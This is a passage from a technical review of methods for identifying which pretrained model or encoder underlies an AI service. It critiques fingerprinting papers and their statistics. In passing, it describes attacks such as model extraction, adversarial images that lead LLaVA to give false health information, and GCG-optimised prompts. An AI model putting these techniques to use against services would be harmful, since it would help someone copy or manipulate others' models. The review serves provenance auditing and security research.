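A classifier that assigned c labels at random and equally often would match on 1/c of the pairs, so 1.5/c is 50% higher than chance. With two classes, the threshold is 0.75. With 100 classes, 1.5/c would be 0.015, which is far too lenient, so the floor of 0.3 applies instead. Chen and colleagues chose that floor by experiment. They built five practice services from each candidate to classify small pictures of clothing, ran the method with only about half of the candidates available, and looked for a floor that gave many correct answers and few false ones.

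Suppose a service sorts photographs into ten classes, and the investigator has seven candidates and 100 pairs for each. That takes 7 × 100 × 2 = 1,400 queries. (If the investigator uses the same 100 photographs for every candidate, each photograph needs to be sent only once, and the total falls to 800.) Suppose 91 of the pairs made for ResNet18 match, while the other candidates have 41, 30, 25, 22, 19 and 18 matches. The highest proportion is 0.91, well above 0.3, so the investigator picks ResNet18.

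If ResNet18 had been missing from the list, the highest proportion would have been 0.41. That is also above 0.3, so the method would have named the wrong model.

The lead over the runner-up is a useful sign of this danger. Chen and colleagues divide that lead by the standard deviation of all the proportions and call the result eccentricity. In this example, eccentricity is (0.91 − 0.41) / 0.24, or about 2.1. They report it as a measure of confidence but don't use it in the decision.

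### False matches

A service can also give both images in many pairs the same label because it puts nearly every unfamiliar image in one class. If it returned "1" for everything, all seven candidates would have a perfect matching proportion. A digit classifier built on VGG19 came close to this, giving the same label to both images in 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet. The probing images were photographs of everyday scenes, which don't fit any digit class.

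Chen and colleagues respond by ignoring matches on the most common label and calling the remaining matches the supporting set. If the 91 matches for ResNet18 consist of 40 ships, 30 birds and 21 lorries, the supporting set has 51 members. If 88 of the 91 matches are ships, it has only three.

How large does the set need to be? Chen and colleagues compare the service with a random classifier, which divides all possible images among its classes without regard to what they show. Let p₁ be the share of images in its largest class, p₂ the share in the next largest, and so on. The shares add up to 1, so p₂ is at most 1/2. For a match outside the largest class, the second image therefore had at most a 1/2 chance of receiving the first one's label. For K such matches, the chance is at most (1/2)^K. This is no more than a chosen level α when

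K ≥ ⌈log₂(1/α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.01, log₂(100) is about 6.64, so the supporting set needs seven members. The stricter version of the method accepts an answer only if the set is at least that large, and otherwise sends more pairs until the budget runs out.

This argument is flawed because the bound applies to one particular sequence of answers, whereas a false positive rate depends on the chance of getting seven or more such matches anywhere among the 100 pairs. A random classifier that splits images evenly between two labels would match on about 50 of the 100 pairs, roughly half of them with each label. Its supporting set would have about 22 members, so it would pass almost every time.

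In that case, the threshold τ prevents the error, since 50 matches are far short of the 75 needed with two classes. A random classifier that favors one label can reach 75, but then few of its matches have the rarer label. Against 100 pairs from one candidate, a two-class random classifier passes both tests at most about 1.3% of the time, and this maximum occurs when it gives one label to about four fifths of the images. The two tests together therefore come close to the intended 1%, though the proof doesn't show this. An investigator with seven candidates gives such a classifier seven chances to pass.

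### How often it was right

Chen and colleagues tested seven pretrained models, including two versions of AlexNet trained by different organisations. They used each model to build services for six tasks, with three designs of new layers per task, which gave 126 targets. The tasks included distinguishing dogs from cats and sorting photographs into 100 classes, and one task was tagging faces with 40 attributes. With the pretrained layers frozen and 100 pairs per candidate, the method identified the right model for all 126 targets.

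The table shows the results for smaller budgets, with photographs or random noise as probing images. A random guess among seven candidates would be right 14.3% of the time.

| Pairs per candidate | Correct, photographs | Targets with enough support, photographs | Correct, random noise | Targets with enough support, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7% | 0 of 126 | 19.8% | 0 of 126 |
| 2 | 61.1% | 0 | 29.4% | 0 |
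| 5 | 84.1% | 0 | 42.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 95.2% | 32 | 50.8% | 0 |
| 20 | 97.6% | 97 | 57.1% | 16 |
| 50 | 100% | 125 | 62.7% | 36 |
| 100 | 100% | 126 | 65.1% | 41 |

Every answer with enough support was correct, even with random noise. But requiring that support discards many correct answers when the budget is small. With ten pairs per candidate, the method identified 120 targets correctly, and only 32 of those answers had enough support to be accepted.

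Noise worked badly because the services often gave nearly all of it the same label. Probing works best with images that resemble the operator's own. When Chen and colleagues probed the digit classifiers with pictures of digits, they identified the pretrained layers of every classifier with 100 pairs, and the supporting sets were much larger than with photographs.

They also compared their method with that of Wang and colleagues on 42 services that had a single new layer and returned scores. With more than ten pairs, their own method was about as accurate, although it used only the labels.

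The method did worse on services that contained none of the candidate models. Of 18 services built on GoogLeNet, which was not a candidate, it returned "no answer" for 13 and named a wrong model for five. Of 36 services trained from scratch, it returned "no answer" for 31 and wrongly named a pretrained model for five.

These are false positive rates of 28% and 14%. Suppose an auditor checks 100 services, of which ten contain a candidate and the other 90 behave like the GoogLeNet targets. Even if the method identifies all ten correctly, at the 28% rate it will falsely flag about 25 of the others. Eighteen targets are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and all of them shared one pretrained model. Testing with the supporting set might have revealed some of these errors, but Chen and colleagues report that test only for the 126 targets whose model was on the list.

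### Unknown depth and fine-tuning

In these experiments, the investigator knew how many layers the operator had reused. When that number is unknown, Chen and colleagues suggest making pairs for several depths and testing the shallowest first. The investigator then tests greater depths until the method returns "no answer", and keeps the last candidate and depth it returned before that.

They grouped the layers into blocks and tried this on frozen models. The method still identified all 126 targets when the operator had dropped the last block, but only 83 (65.9%) when the operator had dropped the last two. Their explanation is that early layers detect much the same edges and textures in every model, and most of the differences between models are in deeper layers.

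Identification is harder when the operator fine-tunes f, because the service then contains an altered version of it. Accuracy generally fell as the operator fine-tuned more blocks. The winning candidate's lead shrank most for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, which all use batch normalisation between their convolutional layers.

Batch normalisation subtracts a running average from each value and divides the result by a running standard deviation. If a layer's average is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, a value of 6 comes out as 1. If training on the operator's images moves the average to 5 and the standard deviation to 4, the same value comes out as 0.25. Changes like this in many layers can separate features that used to match. This is a plausible cause, but Chen and colleagues did not test it separately, and the three models also differ from the rest in other ways.

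The number of fine-tuned blocks is also a rough guide to how much a model has changed. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four or five blocks, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a hundredth of its earlier value. Accuracy sometimes recovered, probably because the weights changed less.

An attack by Wang and colleagues suggests how quickly matched features can stop working as more of the model is retrained. They altered one photograph almost invisibly so that its features resembled those of another, and checked whether the service gave it the other photograph's label. This worked 92.6% of the time on a face classifier with only a new last layer, 43.7% on a traffic-sign classifier with the first 10 of 16 layers frozen, and 1.1% on a flower classifier whose operator had fine-tuned every layer. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. The attack is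 also harder than identification because it limits the visible change, so the method of Chen and colleagues should degrade less sharply.

Operators can exploit this weakness. Chen and colleagues found that cropping the inputs and training the features away from the original each made the method less effective.

In *Fingerprinting Pre-trained Encoders under Arbitrary Downstream Fine-Tuning via Adversarial Shifting*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer approach that uses larger groups of images instead of pairs. They optimise the images until their features form a tight cluster, called a feature island. Any new layers should put the whole cluster in one class, and the test takes a vote, so a few stray labels have little effect. Xu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.96. Matching rates were above 0.9 when the operator retrained only the last layer, and the method also worked well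 when the operator updated every parameter.

### A wrong candidate that resembles the right one

Identifying a model requires ruling out similar models as well as a random classifier. Investigators are much more likely to confuse VGG19 with VGG16, a slightly shallower model with a very similar design trained on the same photographs, than with a classifier that ignores its input.

Chen and colleagues built three dog-or-cat classifiers on VGG16. The pairs made for VGG19 matched on 66%, 76% and 86% of attempts. The pairs made for VGG16 matched more often, so the method correctly identified VGG16. But VGG19's pairs still exceeded the 75% threshold for two-class classifiers on two of the three. If VGG16 had been missing from the candidate set, the method could have named VGG19 for both.

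A supporting set of seven would not be enough to identify the pretrained model. A classifier built on VGG16 is not random, so the test should reject the random classifier in that case too, and the rejection does not show which VGG model was used. With 100 classes instead of two, the VGG19 pairs matched on only 13%, 4% and 8% of attempts. The same matching proportion is therefore much stronger evidence on a service with many classes.

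In another experiment, closer to this problem, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each of three pretrained models to contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a particular visual pattern triggers. They then tried to identify which of the six models each service was built on. They were right about 19 of 27 services built on backdoored models and 15 of 27 built on clean ones, or 63% overall. Recognising the original model every time but guessing between its clean and backdoored versions would give about 50%.

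A better comparison is with real models that weren't built on the candidate. The investigator could build a few dog-or-cat classifiers on VGG16 and send them the VGG19 pairs. If those pairs match about 80% of the time, then an 80% match on the disputed service is no reason to think it uses VGG19 rather than VGG16.

*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison when making the images. It optimises ten groups of ten images. Images in the same group should have similar features and predicted classes in the protected model, but their predicted classes should vary in three independently trained classifiers. Consistent answers within a group are then evidence that the tested model is not an unrelated one trained for the same task, which is a much more demanding test than beating a random classifier.

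Geng and colleagues' method had an AUC of 1.0 for fine-tuned classifiers on all three of their datasets, with 50 independently trained models as the negative cases. The AUC fell to between 0.45 and 0.56, about the level of guessing, after distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs. A distilled model need not inherit any weights, so its features can be quite different. The fingerprints did survive when someone replaced a classifier's last layers to make it locate or outline objects.

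*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sets up its test similarly. Its null hypothesis is that the customised model is not close to the proposed parent, which better matches what an auditor wants to know.

Labels are sometimes only enough to identify a family of models. *FBI* (2022) describes a method that uses ordinary images and relies on differences in which ones are hard for each model to classify. When the method cannot determine which modified version a service uses, it can often still identify the original model. For a two-class service, it may only be possible to tell from the labels that the model is one of the VGG models.

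### Narrowing the candidates by timing

An investigator can use response times to shorten the list of candidate architectures before sending any optimised images, because deeper networks generally take longer to answer. In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) recorded the range of response times for 27 image architectures and kept only those whose range included the target's time. The right architecture stayed on the list for 98.5% of 135 test models.

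They then sent five altered photographs, chosen because the remaining architectures gave them different scores, and took a majority vote. This identified 88.8% of the targets with fewer than 20 queries each, even though every layer had been open to fine-tuning. However, the method needed the top five scores and ten models of each architecture trained on the target's own task. Shukla and colleagues also ran the targets on their own server, so their timing ranges would not carry over directly to a commercial service, whose response time depends on its hardware and how busy it is. Timing mostly reflects architecture, so it would not separate the two versions of AlexNet that Chen and colleagues told apart.

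*Decepticon*, by Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, used finer measurements, timing the individual operations that language models ran on a graphics processor. Models with the same architecture but different developers had different timing patterns, largely because they used different software. Fine-tuned models kept the pattern of their pretrained model. But collecting these timings requires monitoring the hardware, which a customer cannot do through an ordinary interface.

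Someone observing a customer's encrypted connection may also be able to identify a hosted language model from the size and timing of the data it sends. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that these patterns differ between models, though its measurements could not separate a model's own speed from the effects of the system that serves it.

### Copying a service

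Identifying the pretrained model gives an attacker a head start on copying the whole service. Chen and colleagues tried this on four classifiers for CIFAR-10, the set of photographs in ten classes, built on AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19. They sent each service photographs from CIFAR-100, recorded the top labels and trained a copy to reproduce them. Some copies started from the right pretrained model, some from another, and some from scratch.

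They measured each copy's accuracy and fidelity, the share of images on which it agreed with the original. Given at least 10,000 queries, the copies that started from the right pretrained model did best on both. These copies did fairly well even when their new layers had a different design from the operator's, so the attacker did not need to know that design. Identifying the pretrained model first, with 100 pairs for each of seven candidates, would add 1,400 queries to those 10,000.

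## Identifying an encoder that can only be queried

To make their pairs of images, Chen and colleagues need each candidate's weights. But some companies, including Google and Microsoft, sell access to an image encoder (a pretrained model that turns an image into features) and keep its weights private. A developer sends in photographs, gets back their features and trains a small classifier on those features. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a method for an investigator who can query the candidates and the disputed service but can't see any weights.

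The method needs full lists of features from the candidates but only labels from the disputed service. It also assumes that the developer left the encoder unchanged. This assumption is safer here than usual, because a developer who only rents an encoder generally can't fine-tune it.

The paper has two versions with different experiments, one from 2024 and one from May 2025.

### Finding matching images by trial and error

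As in the method of Chen and colleagues, the investigator takes an ordinary photograph x, here called the objective image. They then search for an attack image x′ that has nearly the same features in the candidate f. The quantity to minimise is

L(x′) = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

With the weights, the investigator could calculate how L changes with each pixel. Without them, they have to estimate it from queries. They pick a random direction μ, which is a pattern of small changes to all the pixels, and query the candidate twice, once with the pattern added to the image and once with it subtracted. If L is 9.2 after adding and 8.8 after subtracting, they should move the image a little in the subtracting direction. Combining S random directions gives an estimate of the gradient:

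∇L(x′) ≈ (d/S) · Σ [ (L(x′ + εμₛ) − L(x′ − εμₛ)) / 2ε ] · μₛ

Here d is the number of values in the image, each μₛ has length 1, and ε sets the size of the trial change. With ε = 5, the value in the first version of the paper, the fraction in the example is 0.4 / 10, or 0.04. Researchers call this a zeroth-order method because it uses only values of L, not its derivatives.

The search starts from random noise. At each step, it rescales the estimated gradient so that the largest change to any pixel value has a fixed size, subtracts it from the image, and clips pixel values to the valid range.

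The gradient estimates are crude because an attack image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, so d = 12,288, and 100 random directions cover little of that space. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is typically about √(100 / 12,288), or 0.09. Each step is therefore mostly perpendicular to the true gradient and makes only slight progress downhill. This progress accumulates over many steps because the perpendicular parts largely cancel.

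In the first version, Fu and colleagues tried between 25 and 100 directions per step. The number made little difference for a service built on Hugging Face's copy of ResNet-34. For a service built on Microsoft's ResNet-50, the right candidate stood out more clearly with more directions.

### What it costs

In the May 2025 version, the investigator uses ten objective images, makes five attack images for each, and takes 100 steps per attack image. Each step uses 100 directions and therefore 200 queries. The total for one candidate is

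10 × 5 × 100 × 200 = 1,000,000 queries.

Google and Microsoft both charged $0.0001 per image in May 2025, so each candidate cost about $100. At Voyage AI's price, each candidate would have cost about $30 for small images.

Nearly all of these queries go to the company that sells the encoder. With six candidates, the disputed service receives only the ten objective images and 50 attack images for each candidate, a total of 310 queries that its operator could easily overlook. The encoder's owner is much more likely to notice, because it receives a million images of near-noise. The investigator has to send those queries only once per candidate, because the attack images can be reused.

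Fu and colleagues argue that the candidate set can be small because most developers get their encoders from a few reputable companies. That may hold for rented encoders, but there are many more public ones. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks at least 97 pairings of an encoder with a language model, and several of the encoders come in more than one size. Testing fifty candidates with this method would cost $5,000, although an investigator who can download the weights doesn't need to estimate gradients.

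### From labels to a named encoder

For each candidate, the investigator computes a score ζ, which for a classifier is the matching proportion that Chen and colleagues use. They then compare the candidates using

zᵢ = (ζᵢ − mean of all N scores) / (standard deviation of all N scores).

If exactly one candidate has a z above 1.7, the method names it. Otherwise it returns "no answer".

In the first version, for example, Fu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier built on Hugging Face's ResNet-50. That candidate scored 57.5%, Microsoft's ResNet-50 scored 22%, and the other four scored between 9.5% and 11.5%. The mean was 20.25% and the standard deviation about 18.8 percentage points, so Hugging Face's ResNet-50 had a z-score of (57.5 − 20.25) / 18.8, or 1.98. Microsoft's ResNet-50 had a z-score of only 0.09, and the method identified the encoder correctly.

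### How often it was right

In the May 2025 version, Fu and colleagues tested the method on 18 image services. They used six encoders: ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 from Hugging Face, the same two designs from Microsoft, MobileNetV3, and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. On each encoder they built three classifiers, for CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes). The method identified the right encoder for 16 services and returned "no answer" for the other two.

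In the first version, the attack identified the right encoder for all 24 services tested, including those for a fourth task. That experiment used 200 attack images per candidate instead of 50, and twice as many steps for each. The extra images and steps probably explain the difference.

All six encoders were public models, and Fu and colleagues chose not to use their weights. A company selling access to an encoder might limit the rate of queries or block a customer who sends a million noisy images.

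The design of the operator's own layers seems to matter little. In the first version, Fu and colleagues built four classifiers on the same encoder, with one to four new layers, and the z-scores hardly changed. They also retrained the new layers five times for each of 12 image services. The method never identified a wrong encoder, and its results were consistent for every service except an SVHN classifier built on Microsoft's ResNet-50.

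Here too, knowing the encoder helps an attacker copy the service. Fu and colleagues compared copies made with the right encoder, with a wrong one and with none, and report that their attack improved accuracy and fidelity by a factor of 2 to 20. The upper figure is partly due to how poorly the other copies performed. Accuracy can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or less, which is possible with the 101 classes of Food-101 but not with the ten of CIFAR-10, where guessing already gives 10%.

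### A service that answers in sentences

Fu and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open vision-language model that passes features from a CLIP encoder to a language model. LLaVA takes images and text and answers in text rather than labels, so they tested whether it treated each attack image and its objective image alike by asking it to rate their similarity from 0 to 1. They asked again with the images in the opposite order and averaged the two ratings.

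The seven candidates all came from the CLIP family or its open reproduction, OpenCLIP. In the first version, the correct candidate, CLIP ViT-L/14-336px, had an average rating of 0.72. The runner-up had 0.65 and the lowest had 0.55. CLIP ViT-L/14, which has the same design but takes smaller images, had 0.60, so the method separated two very similar models. The correct candidate's z was 1.76, just above the threshold.

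Fu and colleagues then showed that an attacker who knows the encoder can prepare harmless-looking images that lead LLaVA to give false health information.

### Why the z-test is unreliable

The mean and standard deviation in the formula for z include the score under test, so an outlying score also inflates the standard deviation that it is measured against. Suppose that one candidate scores a and the other N − 1 all score b, with a above b. The first candidate's score is (a − b)(N − 1)/N above the mean, and the standard deviation is (a − b)/√N. Dividing one by the other gives

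z = (N − 1)/√N,

which is the largest value z can take. The difference a − b has cancelled out, so a candidate that matches every time gets the same z as one that matches once, provided that the others are all equal.

This happened with the Food-101 service built on CLIP. In the May 2025 version, one of the 50 attack images made for CLIP matched, and none of the 250 made for the other candidates did. That gives a z of 2.04, the maximum for six candidates, but a single chance match would have fallen on CLIP one time in six. In the first version, 19 of CLIP's 200 attack images matched and none of the other 1,000 did. This is far stronger evidence, yet z was again 2.04.

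Fu and colleagues chose 1.7 as the threshold because only 4.45% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.7 standard deviations above its mean, and they take this as the false positive rate. That would be right if the investigator were testing one candidate and already knew the mean and standard deviation of wrong candidates' scores. But the investigator estimates both from a few scores and tests every candidate on the list against the threshold.

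Grubbs' test, a standard outlier test, has this form and takes both facts into account. The last column below uses the same calculation to give the chance that the rule selects an encoder when no candidate is correct and the candidates' scores are independent draws from one normal distribution.

| Candidates | Largest possible z | Chance of naming a wrong encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0% |
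| 5 | 1.79 | 3% |
| 6 | 2.04 | 12% |
| 7 | 2.27 | 18% |

With four candidates, the method can never return an answer, however clear the evidence. With six, the number used for the image services, the false positive rate is nearly three times the stated rate. The LLaVA answer was correct, but the test alone is only weak evidence for it, because seven unrelated scores would produce a z of 1.76 or more about 14% of the time.

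Real scores are also neither normally distributed nor independent. Many are exactly zero, and encoders of similar design tend to score alike. Fu and colleagues also tested the rule with the true encoder removed from the list, leaving five candidates. Their test on six CIFAR-10 services produced one false positive, although they write in the introduction to the May 2025 version that the attack "never makes false-positive predictions", even in this case. With Hugging Face's ResNet-34 removed, the remaining scores were 2%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%, so a single matching image gave a wrong encoder a z of 1.79, which was enough for the rule to name it.

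They ran this test only on CIFAR-10, but the published scores allow the same calculation for the other tasks. On Food-101, removing Hugging Face's ResNet-50 leaves scores of 0%, 0%, 8%, 0% and 2%. The 8% score has a z of 1.73, which gives a second false match. For seven of the 18 services, the remaining scores are all equal, so the standard deviation is zero and z is undefined, which an investigator would presumably treat as "no answer".

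The first version has more services and more attack images, and the same calculation on its scores gives four false matches in 24 services, or 17%:

| Task | True encoder, removed from the list | Encoder named instead | Its score | Next highest score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 (Hugging Face) | ResNet-50 (Microsoft) | 22% | 11.5% | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-50 (Hugging Face) | 0.5% | 0% | 1.79 |
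| STL-10 | ResNet-50 (Hugging Face) | ResNet-50 (Microsoft) | 41% | 13% | 1.78 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-50 (Microsoft) | ResNet-50 (Hugging Face) | 37.5% | 11.5% | 1.77 |

STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes. The MobileNetV3 result again depends on a single matching image, out of 200. In the other three cases, the method chose the right design but from the wrong company. Those scores are still informative, because they show that the two ResNet-50 models are similar enough in some way for images to transfer between them. But an investigator trying to learn whose model the service used would have accused the wrong company.

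### A better test

As in the VGG example, the investigator could send candidate A's attack images to practice services built on other encoders. If the images work better on the disputed service than on any of 99 practice services, the chance of such a result is roughly 1 in 100 if the disputed service wasn't built on A. With six candidates, the investigator should also divide their acceptable false positive rate by six.

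Raw scores would be misleading, because accidental matches are much more common on some services than on others. In the first version, wrong candidates scored about 40% on one CIFAR-10 service and almost nothing on another. On the service built on CLIP, every wrong candidate scored exactly 20%, probably because the service gave all of their attack images the same label, which it also gave to two of the ten objective images. It would be better to compare A's lead over the median score of the other candidates, which removes this shared rate of accidental matches but, unlike z, still depends on the size of the lead.

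To build practice services, the investigator can buy the features of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs for about $5 per encoder and train any number of small classifiers on them. Getting a variety of encoders is harder, but it matters more than adding services, because ninety-nine classifiers built on five encoders reveal little about a sixth. The encoders should include A's closest relatives, such as another company's model of the same design.

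*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes a method that uses this kind of comparison, setting its limits with one pool of copied models and another of independently trained ones.

### Newer vision-language models

LLaVA-1.5 is an old and fairly easy target because its encoder is an unmodified public model. Many developers fine-tune the whole vision-language model, including the encoder, and inputs made for the original encoder then often stop working.

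In *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) altered photographs so that LLaVA-1.5 gave a prearranged answer to an odd question, then tested the photographs on fine-tuned copies of the model. When they optimised the images in the ordinary way, the copies gave that answer only 2% to 3% of the time. They then optimised the images to make the answer more likely while also adjusting the model's weights to make it less likely. The resulting images worked on 52% of attempts after full fine-tuning and 55% after LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

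An operator can easily spot a prearranged answer that has nothing to do with the picture. Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, use a less obvious signal. Their altered photographs make the model slightly more likely to use words from a secret list covering half its vocabulary, so it still describes the picture sensibly. For each photograph, they set the threshold high enough that no unrelated model in their calibration set exceeds it, a kind of calibration the z-test lacks.

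On fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 31% to 67% of the photographs exceeded their thresholds. On versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 43% to 89% did. No photograph exceeded its threshold on the unrelated models, which included a larger LLaVA and a smaller Qwen. That last result is informative only if Zhao and colleagues used different models to set the thresholds.

Both methods need the original model's weights and trace a complete vision-language model instead of its encoder, so they cannot replace Fu and colleagues' method when a candidate can only be queried.

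Some newer models also lack an encoder that an investigator could rent and test. Of the six models examined in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), the LLaVA models use CLIP and Idefics3 uses SigLIP, both public encoders, but the Qwen models use encoders trained specifically for them. An investigator can extract Qwen's encoder from the published weights, but cannot do this with an unreleased model. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) describes other models, including Gemma 4 and Fuyu, that have no separate vision encoder to identify.

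If a model has an encoder, an investigator may be able to shorten the list of candidates before paying for attack images. Most of these encoders cut an image into square patches, and *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) presents a way to infer their size from a model's answers. Four of the seven candidates for LLaVA, including the correct one, use patches 14 pixels wide. Narrowing the list to those four would save about $300, but the z-test could then never identify any of them.

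## Identifying the base model of a text or image generator

An investigator can change the pixels of an image by tiny amounts, and a classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time. Chatbots, however, read text as tokens, which are words or word-pieces from a fixed list, so an investigator can't make the word "cat" slightly more like "dog". They also usually choose each token of an answer at random, so the same question can get different answers.

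Asking the same question repeatedly reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time, an investigator who asks once could easily see the less likely answer, but in 100 answers "dog" will outnumber "cat" only about 2% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct for changes that the operator made. Fine-tuning changes how often the model gives each answer, and so can the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before the user's message.

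Much of the later work builds on three methods from 2024. TRAP and ProFLingo optimise prompts until the base model gives an answer chosen in advance, then check whether the service gives the same answer. LLMmap sends a few fixed questions and trains a classifier to recognise models by their answers.

### Prompts that survive fine-tuning

Researchers mostly optimise prompts with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to estimate which token swaps might help. It tries a batch of these swaps, keeps the best and repeats the process hundreds of times. Like the image search of Chen and colleagues, GCG requires the candidate model's weights.

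A prompt that GCG finds on the base model alone often stops working after fine-tuning. Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, deal with this by searching on several models at once:

1. Pick some tokens at random and have the base model extend them with tokens to which it gives a very low probability. The result is gibberish in a mixture of scripts.
2. Record the base model's most likely answer, y, to the gibberish.
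3. Fine-tune one or two copies of the base model on ordinary tasks. Then swap tokens in the prompt x to make y likely in the base model and in the copies, under several system prompts h:

   maximise over x: Σ_M Σ_h log p_M(y | h, x),

   where M runs over the base model and its copies.
4. Run the search repeatedly (20 times in their experiments), and accept the prompt only if it succeeds in several independent runs.

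The copies are shadow models, from which the investigator can learn how fine-tuning tends to change the answers, without having seen the operator's data. The logarithm heavily penalises a prompt that fails on even one copy. If y has a probability of 0.9 in each of three models, the logarithms add up to about −0.3, but if the probabilities are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, they add up to about −4.6.

Tsai and colleagues made ten fingerprints for each of four base models, so a test takes only ten queries. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion weights, on three datasets in turn. Afterwards, 62.5% of the fingerprints optimised on the base model alone still worked. All of those optimised on one or two fine-tuned copies as well as the base model still worked, even though the copies had been trained on different tasks from the three in the test.

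They also tested nine derivatives of Llama 2 7B published by others. Between 20% and 100% of the fingerprints matched on each, and Meditron, a medical model, had the lowest match rate. No fingerprints matched on any of the five unrelated models tested. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample. A test that wrongly flagged 45% of unrelated models would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on five of them.

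Tsai and colleagues offer a proof that a model's responses to rare prompts should survive fine-tuning. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning data contains almost no gibberish, so training hardly changes how the model responds to it. Their experiments are better evidence than the proof, which covers a single training step, while real fine-tuning takes thousands. The proof also assumes that the effects of ordinary text on the fingerprint roughly cancel out, which is most of what it would need to show.

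*SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also optimises prompts on several related models and prompt formats together. It averages the log-probability of a chosen answer over N models and K formats, and hides the unusual tokens in the cells of a table. Its reported success rates are mostly multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts. RAP-SM ("robust adversarial prompt via shadow models") is a similar method.

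Prompts optimised on Llama 2 7B alone worked on 14% of attempts with the chat model Vicuna and 8% with a Chinese version of Llama. Adding a smaller, pruned related model and a second format to the optimisation raised these rates to 56% and 60%. On nine unrelated models, the average was about 3.5%.

The results were much worse for derivatives with extensive further training. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on a large amount of code, much as Cursor made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, and the improved prompts worked in only 12% of attempts on it. On Llemma, a mathematics model, they worked in 4%, about the same as on an unrelated model. An investigator testing a model like Composer 2 can therefore expect a weak signal at best.

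### Preferences between pairs of words

A long prearranged answer fails if fine-tuning changes any part of it. LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), instead checks only which of two words a model prefers. It starts from 300 pairs of words in the same category, such as "cat" and "dog". Each prompt consists of the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and 20 further tokens optimised with GCG.

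Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the base model's scores for the two words before it converts scores to probabilities, and let m = z⁺ − z⁻. The search minimises

−log σ(m) + α·|m| + β·max(0, R − z⁺),

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) and R is the combined score of all other words. The first term rewards a preference for the first word. The second discourages a strong preference in either direction. The third applies when the other words together outweigh the first word, because the comparison is useless if the model hardly ever says either one.

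Hu and colleagues set α to 0.5. For positive m, the slope of the first two terms is α − 1/(1 + e^m), which is zero at m = 0 and positive above it, so these terms are lowest when the two words are equally likely. With α = 0.25, they would be lowest when the first word was three times as likely as the second. Near a tie, the preference depends on fine details of the model, and there is little reason for an unrelated model to share it. Fine-tuning can also easily reverse the preference, which is why the method needs hundreds of pairs and tolerates many changes.

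If the interface returns probabilities, the investigator can read each preference from one query. Otherwise, they send each prompt 100 times and count how often each word appears, which takes 30,000 queries. In either case, they then compute the share of the 300 preferences that match the base model's.

To decide how much agreement is enough, Hu and colleagues measured the agreement of 13 unrelated models and set the threshold at

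mean + 1.64 × standard deviation.

For example, if unrelated models agreed on 50% of the pairs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a service would need 170 matches out of 300. This test resembles the z-test of Fu and colleagues but avoids its main flaw, because the mean and standard deviation come only from models known to be unrelated. If agreement rates are normally distributed, the threshold should give a false positive rate of 5%, or about 7% after allowing for the small number of models.

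LLMPrint was tested on 693 published variants of five base models. Some were fine-tuned and others were quantised, which means their weights were rounded to save memory. The table shows how many variants LLMPrint detected from generated words alone.

| Base model | Fine-tuned variants detected | Quantised variants detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85 of 90 | 20 of 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 92 of 103 | 63 of 64 |
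| Qwen3 8B | 45 of 48 | 56 of 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 98 of 102 | 56 of 63 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 104 of 120 | 9 of 10 |

LLMPrint detected 628 of the 693 variants (91%) as derived from their base models. Hu and colleagues also compared each base model with the variants of the other four, and these 2,772 comparisons produced about eight false positives. Of the fine-tuned variants of Llama 3 8B, LLMPrint detected 94% with no false positives, LLMmap detected 79% with a false positive rate of 8%, and TRAP detected 60% with a false positive rate of 50%.

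This is the strongest evidence so far that an investigator can identify a language model's base model from its output text alone. But all the negative cases descend from the same five base models, so they are far less varied than one would expect from 2,772 comparisons. The false positive rate for Llama 3 8B also rose to 9.3% when Hu and colleagues sent each prompt 200 times instead of 100. They attribute this to chance agreement, which is odd because more samples should make each preference clearer. The threshold may be less reliable than the main results suggest.

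Hu and colleagues also argue that LLMPrint mostly misses variants that fine-tuning has damaged. The fine-tuned variants of Mistral 7B that it missed had lost an average of about 22 percentage points on the worst of three benchmarks. But the missed variants of the DeepSeek model had lost only about 6 points, so damage can't fully explain the misses.

### Comparing how answers change

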